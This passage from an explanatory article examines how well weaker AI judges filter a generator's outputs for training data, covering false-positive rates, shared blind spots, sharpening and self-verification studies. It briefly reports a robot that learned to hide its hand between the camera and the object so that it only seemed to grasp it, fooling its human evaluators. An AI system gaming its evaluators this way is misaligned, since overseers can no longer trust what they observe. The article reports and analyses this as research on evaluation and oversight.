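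There are only 288 valid 4×4 grids, so a simple program could solve any of these puzzles by searching them all. Solving and checking are both trivial for that program, but most of the models were bad at both. Checking a solution means inspecting four rows, four columns and four boxes, and confirming that the puzzle's original numbers are unchanged. If a model misreads each row, column or box 5% of the time, independently, it will judge all twelve correct in a valid grid only 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

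Song and colleagues suspect that the models' initial training included plenty of maths checking but little Sudoku checking. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. If they are right, a judge's skill at a kind of check depends partly on how often its training included that kind of check, and a developer can only find out how skilled the judge is by testing it.

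### Code and maths

Running a program's tests is as mechanical as checking a Sudoku, and a computer does it without mistakes, but the tests themselves can miss errors. For example, a generator might write a leap-year function that accepts every year divisible by 4. The function would pass tests on 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028, but it would be wrong about 1900 and 2100, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

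A leap-year program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 fails on three years in every 400. A test suite of 20 random years would catch the bug about 14% of the time, and a suite of 100 would catch it about 53% of the time. A tester who knows the rule for centuries would catch it with a single test. So judging with incomplete tests still requires some of the work it was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to understand the problem well enough to anticipate how solutions will fail. The false-positive rate depends on how many of the generator's bugs the tester anticipated.

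For some programs, a tester can check a property of the output without knowing the right output in advance. A sorted list, for example, must be in order and contain the same items as the original. Such tests are easy to write, though they cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A formal proof that the program meets its specification would cover every input, but someone would still have to check that the specification is right.

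For maths problems with a final answer, judging is easiest with an answer key, but a key exists only if somebody has already solved the problem. Without one, the judge can sometimes check the answer by substituting it into the question, as with an equation. Otherwise it has to follow the reasoning, which can still be easier than solving the problem because the solution provides the plan. In the problem about Randy, Peter and Quincy's pictures, the judge could have caught the error just by adding three numbers.

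Lu and colleagues compared nine datasets. They found that judges were more accurate relative to generators, and filtering helped more, on GSM8K, the AIME (a harder high-school maths competition), Sudoku and 3SAT, where the task is to find true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Filtering helped less on matrix multiplication and on tests of general knowledge, science and common sense.

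These are again estimates for test-time selection, averaged over judges both weaker and stronger than the generator. They therefore show which tasks are easier to judge in general, not how well a weaker judge would do. AIME was an outlier, possibly because some models had been trained on similar problems.

Sudoku is in the favorable group here, although most of Song and colleagues' models gained nothing from it. Lu and colleagues used newer models that had been trained further after the initial stage, and 9×9 grids with only 12 empty cells. The contrast is further evidence that the type of puzzle does not by itself determine how well a model can judge it.

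There is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues write that there is none. Freivalds' algorithm multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of numbers and compares the results. On the 4×4 matrices in their test, this takes 48 multiplications instead of the 64 needed for the full product, so it would save little. Any saving also depends on the model using the algorithm in the first place.

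### Facts

On 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, none of the models that Song and colleagues tested gained as much as one percentage point from filtering, and the worst result was a loss of 2.3 points. They had expected this, because a model that lacks the relevant fact can neither answer the question nor recognize the right answer. They report only one judging method, which used the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct" without letting it reason first. The method can't fully explain the poor results, because it produced gains of 2 to 5 points for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K.

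Davidson and colleagues found a much larger advantage for judging facts. They invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each fact. The models learned to tell whether a proposed answer was right before they could produce it. When they were then trained on unrelated facts, they soon lost much of their ability to produce the original answers, but their ability to recognize them faded more slowly. Each model both produced and judged answers, and was trained on the facts themselves rather than on outputs that a judge had selected.

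The same pattern appears with real facts in larger models. When asked for the scores of NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. As a judge, it accepted 80% of correct scores (TPR) and only 12% of incorrect ones (FPR), for a J of 0.68. If those rates applied to the model's own answers, filtering would raise precision from 0.50 to about 0.87.

Davidson and colleagues' results probably would not apply to a model judging its own mistakes. They supplied the incorrect scores, whereas Song and colleagues' models had to judge their own errors. A model's wrong answer is already plausible to that model, so having it check the answer may add little. This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies, although the models and judging methods also differed.

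A weaker model may not have the same gaps in knowledge as a stronger one. Gemini 3 Flash was generally more accurate than GPT 5.4 in these tests, but when the two disagreed about whether to accept an incorrect statement, GPT 5.4 was right about 29% of the time. A weaker judge could therefore catch some of a stronger generator's factual errors, provided that developers can tell when to trust it. However, the two models' mistakes also overlapped. On stock-market prices, where each was more than 90% accurate, they were wrong together over twice as often as expected by chance.

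Smaller models in the same families lost more of their ability to reject incorrect statements than to accept correct ones, which is a problem for small judges because a filter depends heavily on rejecting errors. After training on an updated fact, models produced the new answer but accepted both it and the old one, so a judge like this could let outdated answers into the training data.

### Writing, research and human judgment

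People can recognize great writing without being able to produce it or explain what makes it great. Davidson and colleagues call this an aesthetic gap, and note that language models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. This is encouraging for weak judges, but the gap is hard to measure because there is no answer key for a good essay. Researchers have to use trusted readers' opinions as gold labels, and those readers may disagree.

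Research combines several of these difficulties. A judge may have to know the field, check the calculations and decide whether the question was worth asking. Even in mathematics, where the whole argument is on the page, mistakes can survive until publication. A sign error led to the retraction of three of the papers that OpenAI released without Lean code. In experimental science, a paper may not contain the evidence, and the only reliable check may be to repeat the experiment.

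Human judgment can be enough to train a skill that the judge lacks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the one in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The person could do this without being able to control the robot's joints, because recognizing a backflip takes much less skill than producing one.

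The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the robot's controller to earn a high predicted reward. If the reward model gives one clip a total reward d points higher than the other, the predicted probability that a person will prefer it is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

A difference of 2 points gives a probability of 0.88. The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the probability to 0.84 and keeps an occasional careless choice from distorting the rewards too much.

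A backflip is easy to judge but hard to specify. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that learned one from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula to reward a backflip. It worked, but the resulting movement was less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

The judges in the backflip experiment were the researchers, and expertise can matter even for tasks like these. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that, on two other simulated robots, feedback from one of its own researchers trained better behavior than feedback from non-expert users did, although the expert results came from single runs.

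People also misjudge results when the view hides something they need to see. In another of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluators could not judge depth from the video, so they rewarded this behavior. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

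## Does the same judge become less useful as the generator improves?

If a developer measures a judge's error rates on one generator and then uses the same judge on a stronger one, the judge will have fewer mistakes to catch. In most experiments it also catches a smaller share of them, because the mistakes that a strong generator still makes are harder to spot. The judge could still be a useful filter if it caught the same share as before.

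The evidence comes from comparisons that measured judges' verdicts or filtered answers at test time, without training a generator on the judge's choices.

### Changing one model at a time

Song and colleagues paired models of different sizes from the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families, so the judge was sometimes stronger than the generator and sometimes weaker. The generation–verification gap grew with judge size for a fixed generator and shrank with generator size for a fixed judge.

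Song and colleagues warn that a small judge doesn't always produce a positive gap. A judge that improves a small model's data may therefore fail to improve a larger model's data, or may make it worse.

This effect is easy to miss when each model judges its own answers, because the generator and the judge then improve together. The table below shows what happened when the Qwen-2 models did this on GSM8K. Each model gave its own answers a score from 1 to 10 after a short justification, and the filter kept those that scored at least 8. (The smaller set of GSM8K results given earlier for these models came from a different judging method.)

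| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | +0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | +2.8 | 10.0% |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | +2.0 | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | +2.1 | 14.3% |

The gap stopped growing after the second model, but the larger models had fewer mistakes left to remove, so a gain of two points removed a larger share of them. Song and colleagues conjecture that every tenfold increase in the computing power used in a model's initial training adds the same amount to this share, which is called the relative gap.

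The trend has exceptions. In the Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gap was 6.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The trend was also observed in base models, which have had only their initial training. When Song and colleagues tested three families of models with further training, only the Llama-2 family showed the trend, and it had just three models.

So a developer who scales up both the judge and the generator may keep or increase the benefit of filtering, but one who scales up only the generator should expect to lose some of it.

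### Wrong answers that hold together

The gap combines both of the judge's error rates, so it can't show which one gets worse. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured them separately. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters each served as both generator and judge. The 12 benchmarks included 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 questions on academic subjects and 901 problems that require reasoning about ordinary language. The judges had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

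Strong generators tend to fail on hard problems, which could by itself make their mistakes look harder to spot. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared false-positive rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in the sampled answers, using one wrong answer from each generator per problem.

On maths, Qwen2.5-72B was a fairly good judge of a weaker generator but a very poor judge of a stronger one. It accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Although the judge has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B, it is weaker on difficult maths, solving about 40% of one group of hard problems compared with about 60% for Qwen3-32B.

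The true-positive rate changed much less. It was mostly above 0.7 and came close to 1 for the strongest generators.

We can see how the rise in FPR would affect a training set by putting both FPR values into the precision formula and holding everything else fixed. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time and the judge's TPR is 0.95.

| FPR | J | Precision | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
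| 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 22 points |
| 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 3 points |

In practice the stronger generator would also be right more often, which leaves even less to gain. If the weaker generator's accuracy were 0.40 and the stronger one's were 0.80, the gains would be 26 and 2 points, respectively. With the lower J, reinforcement learning would still move the generator in the right direction, but more slowly.

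Zhou and colleagues attribute the higher FPR to the kind of mistake strong generators make. Weak generators often contradict themselves or get simple arithmetic wrong. A strong generator is more likely to make one mistake early and then reason correctly from it, so the rest of the solution looks fine.

In one of their examples, Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd, which has probability 25/36, or if both are 2, which has probability 1/36. The answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

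Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly but then added the 10/36 chance of an odd sum and concluded the sum was certain to be even. The Qwen2.5-72B judge identified the contradiction, worked out 13/18 and rejected the answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2 and gave 25/36, with no other mistakes. The same judge accepted this answer and repeated the faulty step in its own explanation.

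The judge had just solved the problem correctly, so it had the knowledge it needed. But a convincing solution led it to follow the generator's reasoning instead of checking whether a case was missing. A judge's score as a problem solver can therefore overstate how well it will judge.

One example can't establish a general pattern, so Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors in maths or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the smaller the share of its wrong answers with one of these faults. GPT-4.1-mini might itself miss faults more often in well-written solutions, but it had an easier task than the judges because its instructions stated that every answer was wrong.

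FPR also rose with stronger generators when the judges were reasoning models, which write out much longer reasoning before answering, and when the judge was Qwen3-235B, a far larger model. It still rose when Zhou and colleagues told the Qwen2.5-72B judge to solve each problem before looking for mistakes. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

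Stronger generators don't necessarily make up for this by explaining their answers better. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether explanations from seven models helped raters tell right answers from wrong ones on five benchmarks. The raters were mainly language models, with a smaller study of people. Larger models and models with more post-training were much more accurate, but their explanations were no more useful to the raters and sometimes less useful, particularly when the answer was wrong. Changing an explanation's style or adding statements of confidence made little difference.

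### Harder problems lower the true-positive rate

Zhou and colleagues found that a problem's difficulty, measured by the average rate at which the 15 models solved it, affects a different error rate. Judges rejected more correct answers on harder problems, so the TPR fell. The FPR had no consistent relationship with difficulty, except that the reasoning models accepted fewer wrong answers on easier problems.

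Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the generator's. If the judge's answer is wrong, a correct answer from the generator looks like a mistake. For example, in one problem Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The two bags end up the same if Bob returns either of the two balls that now share a color, out of the six in his bag, so the probability is 1/3. A model with 3 billion parameters got this right, but GPT-4o, a much stronger judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake like this in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

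This habit can make a judge worse than useless when there are only a few possible answers. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It would reject every correct answer, giving a TPR of 0. If the generator's wrong answers were split equally between the two wrong options, half of them would match the judge's choice, giving an FPR of 0.5. J would then be −0.5, and every answer accepted for training would be wrong. With ten options, the FPR would be only 1/9 and J about −0.11.

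Zhou and colleagues found judges with a J below zero on the hardest language problems, some of which have three answer options. They found none on maths problems, which have open-ended answers, or on the ten-option questions about academic subjects.

The two effects may combine as a generator improves. Once it solves nearly all the easy problems, a developer has to use harder ones to find mistakes worth correcting. The wrong answers are then more convincing, and the judge is more likely to reject correct ones. If the FPR is 0.83, any TPR below 0.83 makes J negative.

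### When a weak judge does as well as a strong one

Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker judge, by measuring how much each improved a generator's accuracy when used as a filter. The gap between the two judges narrowed as the generator became stronger, which sounds encouraging for weak judges. The gap also narrowed on the easiest and hardest problems.

But the weak judge had not improved. Both judges accepted most of the strong generators' mistakes, so neither helped much. The largest gain from either judge on strong generators was only about 10 percentage points, and gains on very easy or very hard problems were no larger.

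The precision formula shows how this can happen. Suppose generator accuracy is fixed at 60% and two judges both have a TPR of 0.95. If the better judge has an FPR of 0.20 on a weak generator's mistakes and the worse one has 0.50, they raise precision by 28 and 14 percentage points. If their FPRs rise to 0.80 and 0.85 on a stronger generator's mistakes, the gains fall to 4 and 3 points. The judges are then nearly equal, but the developer has lost most of the benefit of using either.

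A developer who compares only the two judges might conclude that the cheaper one is good enough. To find out whether filtering is worthwhile at all, the developer also has to compare the filtered answers with unfiltered ones.

Using a better problem solver as the judge helps mainly on problems of medium difficulty, where the accuracy of a model's verdicts rose steadily with its ability to solve the problems. On hard maths problems, accuracy soon stopped rising with solving ability. In the group where Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, the two had almost the same balanced accuracy, around 0.7. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and one minus the FPR, so both had a J of about 0.4.

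Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest problems, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some models are better at noticing subtle mistakes, a skill that problem-solving tests don't measure.

A strong judge also doesn't help all generators equally. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered the answers of both, the difference was 2.5 points. GPT-4o was much better at removing the smaller model's mistakes than the larger model's.

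### Judges that share the generator's mistakes

A judge as capable as the generator can still be a poor filter if it makes the same mistakes. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models from seven families, treating the base and further-trained versions of a model as separate families. They compared how models judged their own answers, answers from others in their family, and answers from other families. The judges included models both weaker and stronger than the generator.

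Judging other families produced the largest verifier gains. Gains within a family were smaller, and models gained least from judging themselves.

Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families in the test, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Lu and colleagues suspected that these reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem, which would leave little for a second check to find. They found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two older families that did gain something from judging themselves.

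Lu and colleagues' explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. A phrase like "wait" doesn't prove that a model checked anything, and they did not test what happens when a model stops checking.

These results differ from Song and colleagues' finding that larger models benefit more from judging themselves, partly because Song and colleagues studied older base models, which had not learned to check their work in this way. The measures also differ. Lu and colleagues report the gain in percentage points. Song and colleagues found no steady growth in that measure either, but the relative gap did grow. Their scaling result is therefore not a good reason to expect large gains from having a modern reasoning model filter its own answers.

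The effect of further training supports this view. Lu and colleagues compared the base versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 with versions trained to reason. The training improved problem solving by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. But it also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers, and they gained less from judging themselves and more from judging other families.

Model family is only a rough guide to whether two models solve problems similarly, so Lu and colleagues also compared the text of their solutions. They measured the similarity between the solutions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings. Judges accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Among pairs from different families, verifier gain fell as similarity rose.

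Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by the answers that models give. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 60% of ten-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would both be right on 36% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 2%, for an expected agreement of 38%. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.52. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

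Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Some judges were weaker than the models they marked. The researchers measured similarity and true accuracy separately, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%, so the judge ranked the two in the wrong order.

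Some of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. After Goel and colleagues accounted for the models' accuracy, the correlation fell but remained for every judge. It was between 0.60 and 0.65 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters, and between 0.35 and 0.45 for the four larger ones. The smaller judges, which a developer might choose to save money, were more biased.

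Goel and colleagues say these correlations can't establish that similarity causes the higher marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. The marks also cover both correct and wrong answers, so they don't directly show how much the FPR rises.

A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the generator. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine frontier judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones because their errors overlapped.

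Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of about the same ability, so we can't infer from their result whether a weak judge's mistakes become more or less like a generator's as the generator moves far ahead of it. A weak judge might keep some independence that a frontier judge has lost, but it would still have to notice the generator's mistakes.

### What matters besides the capability gap

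Some of the increase in accepted mistakes may come from a badly set threshold. On three sets of programming problems, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also found that false-positive rates rise with the generator's ability, but for judges that give scores, it attributes the rise to the threshold. If a stronger generator's answers tend to score higher whether they are right or wrong, too many wrong answers will pass a threshold chosen for the old generator. The developer can correct this by choosing a new threshold.

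The judges in Zhou and colleagues' study only answered yes or no, so there was no threshold to adjust. Their FPR rose sharply while their TPR rose slightly, which could be because they became more lenient towards strong generators or because the mistakes became harder to recognize. The two rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, although the prime number example fits the second.

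A judge that must choose between two answers can't be lenient, because it has to reject one. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested judges this way, pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same generator. The weaker generators solved 17–26% of a set of competition-style maths problems on a single attempt, and the stronger ones solved 42–50%.

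The researchers trained three models as judges on the weaker generators' answers, using three training methods. Two of the models were in the weaker group. Every judge was less accurate on the stronger generators' answers, so leniency can't fully explain the general pattern.

Unfamiliarity was part of the problem, because the judges got better at judging the stronger generators' answers when Singh and colleagues trained them on those answers instead. The retrained judges were more accurate on the stronger generators' answers than on the weaker ones', which suggests that a stronger generator's mistakes aren't always harder for a given judge to spot. However, the retraining required gold labels for the new answers, and the judges were still less accurate on questions they had not seen in training.

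A judge can also be good at finding mistakes in general but poor at finding the ones that matter. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each wrong answer its own probability of acceptance. A judge with an FPR of 0.30 could have a 30% chance of accepting each mistake, or it could always accept 30% of mistakes and always reject the rest. The second judge is more harmful to train with, and testing it on mistakes taken from another model or made up by researchers may not reveal which mistakes it always accepts.

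The capability gap is therefore a poor guide to a judge's usefulness. A small judge from a different family, trained on the generator's recent answers and used on problems it can mostly solve, might be a better filter than a larger judge that shares the generator's blind spots. These studies support each part of that choice separately, but none tested the combination. The comparisons also used generators that had not been trained on the judge's choices, so they don't show whether such training would make the judge's errors worse.

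## What does a generator gain from one round of training on selected outputs?

Suppose a generator solves a problem 10% of the time, gives one common wrong answer 30% of the time, and spreads the other 60% over many different wrong answers. A judge accepts only the correct answer and the common wrong one. If developers fine-tune the generator on the accepted outputs and it learns to imitate them exactly, it will give the correct answer 25% of the time and the common wrong one 75% of the time.

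Fine-tuning on selected outputs shifts probability among answers the generator could already sample. An answer that never appeared among the samples can become more likely only indirectly. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on one problem can change how it answers another.

*Is it RL or Data?* shows that a generator can learn to find in one attempt answers it used to find in several, while the set of answers it can reach may change little. The generator was Qwen3-4B-Base, the task was a kind of counting problem with a single whole-number answer, and the judge was a program that had the correct answers. Before training, the generator solved 98% of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts (its pass@64). After reinforcement learning with GRPO, its pass@64 was about 96%, a difference that could be chance, but the accuracy of a single sampled answer rose from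 42.5% to between 70% and 77%.

### Sharpening

A model can sometimes improve by training on outputs it selected itself, even though it receives no new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as sharpening, meaning that training moves the model towards the outputs it would itself score highest. The model already has the information needed to recognize these outputs, but finding them by sampling takes a lot of computation, which training does once, in advance.

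Their theory uses the simplest possible score, the probability that the model gives to a whole answer. Even this score can identify an answer that the model would miss with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token. Suppose a model starts its solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. Method A leads to three different answers equally often, while method B always leads to a fourth. B's answer is the most likely overall, at 40%, compared with 20% for each of A's. But greedy decoding would start with method A and produce one of its answers instead.

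Let y\*(x) be the model's most likely answer to prompt x. A sharpened model gives y\*(x) with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of prompts. To get there, developers sample N answers per prompt, keep the most probable one and fine-tune on it. The number of samples they need depends on the coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / f(y\*(x)|x),

where f is the generator's distribution, as before. For a single prompt, 1/f is the average number of samples it takes for the answer to turn up. If the best answer has a probability of 0.25 on one prompt and 0.01 on another, C is (4 + 100)/2 = 52. Huang and colleagues prove that this method works when N is roughly C/ε, and that in the worst case no method limited to sampling and scoring can avoid the dependence on C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better, under further assumptions.

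The same reasoning applies to a separate judge if we let y\*(x) be the answer that the judge scores highest. A better judge may choose a better target, but it doesn't make the generator produce a rare answer any sooner. This is less of a problem when the judge would accept many different answers, because the generator only needs to produce one of them.

Sharpening helps only if high-scoring answers tend to be correct. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per question and picked the most probable one. This beat ordinary sampling for every combination of model and task, but it did not always beat greedy decoding. GPT-3.5 got worse on GSM8K because short answers have higher probabilities, so this method tended to pick answers that skipped the reasoning.

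They then trained two models on the selected answers, with each model acting as its own judge. Compared with greedy decoding before training, Phi3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on competition maths, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on GSM8K, and Mistral-7B's rose by 9% on competition maths. These figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had done well at test time and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

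### Other reasons for a higher score

A generator's score can rise after training because the selected answers were better than its average answer. It can also rise because the generator learned to finish its answers and state them clearly, which it could have learned from wrong answers too. And if the test reuses the training problems, the generator may have memorized solutions that don't help with other problems.

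*Is it RL or Data?* separates the effect of selection from the effect of formatting. The researchers sampled 192 answers to each of 100 problems, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned the generator on them. The fine-tuning used either easy problems, mixed problems or mixed problems with the extremes removed. A control run instead used GRPO to reward any finished, clearly stated answer, right or wrong.

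| Training | Accuracy, greedy decoding | Accuracy, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 65.9–69.6% | 51.2–54.4% |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7% | 60.3% |
| GRPO, reward for correctness | 74.3–78.8% | 70.1–77.1% |

Fine-tuning on correct answers raised sampled accuracy by about 10 points, but rewarding format raised it by 18, and greedy accuracy barely changed. So even though the filter made no mistakes, the generator may have learned little beyond presentation. The format control was a single run, and all of these results come from one small model and one artificial task. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026), which trains models to reason more briefly, similarly found that adding rejection sampling to fine-tuning on well-formatted answers brought no further improvement.

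To test for memorization, developers have to hold back whole problems, because adding new tests to the training problems can give misleading results. In *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) re-examined a method that trains a model to imitate the predictions it makes after seeing a successful solution and feedback from unit tests. The original evaluation used the training problems with some extra tests added. On those problems, Qwen3-8B gained 18 points even on tests it had not trained with. On new problems it lost 2.5 points, while GRPO gained 3.7. This method does not filter outputs, but evaluating filtering on the training problems would have the same flaw.

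### Eigenvalues and news summaries

Two experiments by Feng and colleagues show how much can depend on the selector. In the first, they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices, which a standard program can calculate exactly. They then used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step, to produce up to 50 candidates for each new matrix. The table compares the model's own choice with the best candidate.

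| Error allowed | Greedy decoding | Model's pick from 50 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 90.4% |
| 1% | 20.2% | 19.2% | 60.4% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 22.9% |

At a tolerance of 1%, the model's candidates included a correct answer three times as often as its chosen answer was correct. Sharpening would not have helped here, because the model did not assign higher probabilities to the correct candidates.

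For the training experiment, Feng and colleagues generated one greedy prediction for each of up to 10 million new matrices, filtered the predictions, and trained a new transformer from scratch on those that remained. The judge knew the true eigenvalues, so it was stronger than the generator, but the researchers also deliberately weakened it by letting through a chosen share of the wrong predictions. Without a filter, training on 10 million examples (50 times the original training set) produced a model that was worse than the generator. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model outperformed the generator once the filter rejected slightly under half of the wrong predictions, so even a poor judge was useful, provided its mistakes were random.

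The second experiment used a collection of 307,000 news articles with professionally written summaries. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of them and had it summarize all the articles. They then selected 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries and fine-tuned Llama-2 on the selection. They compared four ways of selecting:

- The oracle kept the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones.
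- Llama-3, fine-tuned for the task and better at it than the generator, kept the summaries that it found most probable.
- Llama-2, the generator, did the same with its own probabilities.
- Random selection served as the baseline.

Training on the 12.5% of generated summaries that the oracle ranked highest produced a better model than training on the full set of human-written summaries. Training on summaries selected by Llama-2 also produced a model that beat the generator. But selection by Llama-3, a stronger model than Llama-2, was about as good as choosing at random.

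One reason is that the researchers didn't ask either model whether a summary was good. The probability that Llama-3 assigns to a text measures how closely it resembles what Llama-3 would write, which may have little to do with quality among summaries written by Llama-2. In Feng and colleagues' theory, the value of a filter depends on how well the judge agrees with the truth, how well the generator performs, and how the two relate. Using a judge that writes better improves only the first of these. Llama-3 might have done better if the researchers had asked it directly whether each summary was good.

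Llama-2's success doesn't show that it could detect its own mistakes, because it chose among articles as well as among summaries. Feng and colleagues think it favored the ones that were easy to learn from, and most of the articles were also new to it. In the eigenvalue task, where the model had to choose between answers to the same question, its own probabilities didn't help.

Feng and colleagues also simulated an imperfect judge with simple linear classifiers. When the judge mislabelled about 8% of examples, the model was best with around 10,000 selected examples and got worse with more. This is probably because a model learns mostly the overall pattern from a small sample, but also learns the judge's consistent mistakes from a large one.

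### A generator that filters its own solutions

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested self-selection with a much more careful judge. They started with about 53,000 maths, 26,000 science and 9,000 coding questions and discarded the supplied answers. A Qwen3 model wrote up to eight solutions to each question, then checked each one in three stages. It guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real one, looked for errors of fact or logic, and judged whether the solution was complete and correct. Each stage was repeated up to five times, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject a solution. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the first accepted solution to each question.

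The table gives the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over two new tests in each subject. (The paper's abstract adds the two gains together, so its figures are twice as large.)

| Subject | Before training | Change, unfiltered solutions | Change, filtered solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 49.3% | +2.4 | +8.4 |
| Science | 29.7% | +3.3 | +5.6 |
| Coding | 41.3% | −1.6 | +4.2 |

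In coding, the model improved when its training solutions were filtered and got worse when they weren't. In maths and science, part of the gain came from training on the model's own solutions, whether or not they were filtered. The pipeline discards unfinished solutions during generation, so the model may have learned to finish more often.

After training, the model did about as well in one attempt as the original model did with the filter at test time, which took up to 168 calls per problem. On AIME 2026, the trained model scored 69.3% and the original model with the filter scored 68.0%. The sharpening account predicts this, since it holds that training stores the result of a compute-intensive search.

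These results are hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' finding that Qwen3 models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. Training can't fully explain the difference, because here the filter also worked at test time. The design of the judge probably matters. When Lee and Liang replaced the three stages with one simple question about correctness, again asked five times, the gain in maths fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. The tests also differed, and harder tests leave more mistakes to remove. Lee and Liang evaluated the filter by the trained model's scores rather than by the share of accepted solutions that were correct, so we don't know how much it raised precision.

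The size of the gain is also doubtful. On the four maths tests that the researchers used to choose checkpoints, filtered training gained 5.0 points and unfiltered training 3.8, a difference of about one point. The difference was six points on the two final tests, each of which has few problems. The evidence is firmer in coding, where filtering helped by six to eight points on both sets of tests.

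### More samples or a stricter filter

Requiring more verdicts removes wrong solutions, but it removes correct ones too. Suppose a correct solution passes each check 95% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time, independently. With one round of three checks, the judge accepts 86% of correct solutions and 34% of wrong ones. With five rounds, it accepts 46% and 0.5%. (Repeated verdicts from the same model tend to share mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.)

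On an easy question, losing half of the correct solutions doesn't matter much if the generator wrote eight. On a question the generator gets right one time in eight, a single sample has only a 6% chance of being both correct and accepted. Eight samples have a 38% chance of including at least one such solution.

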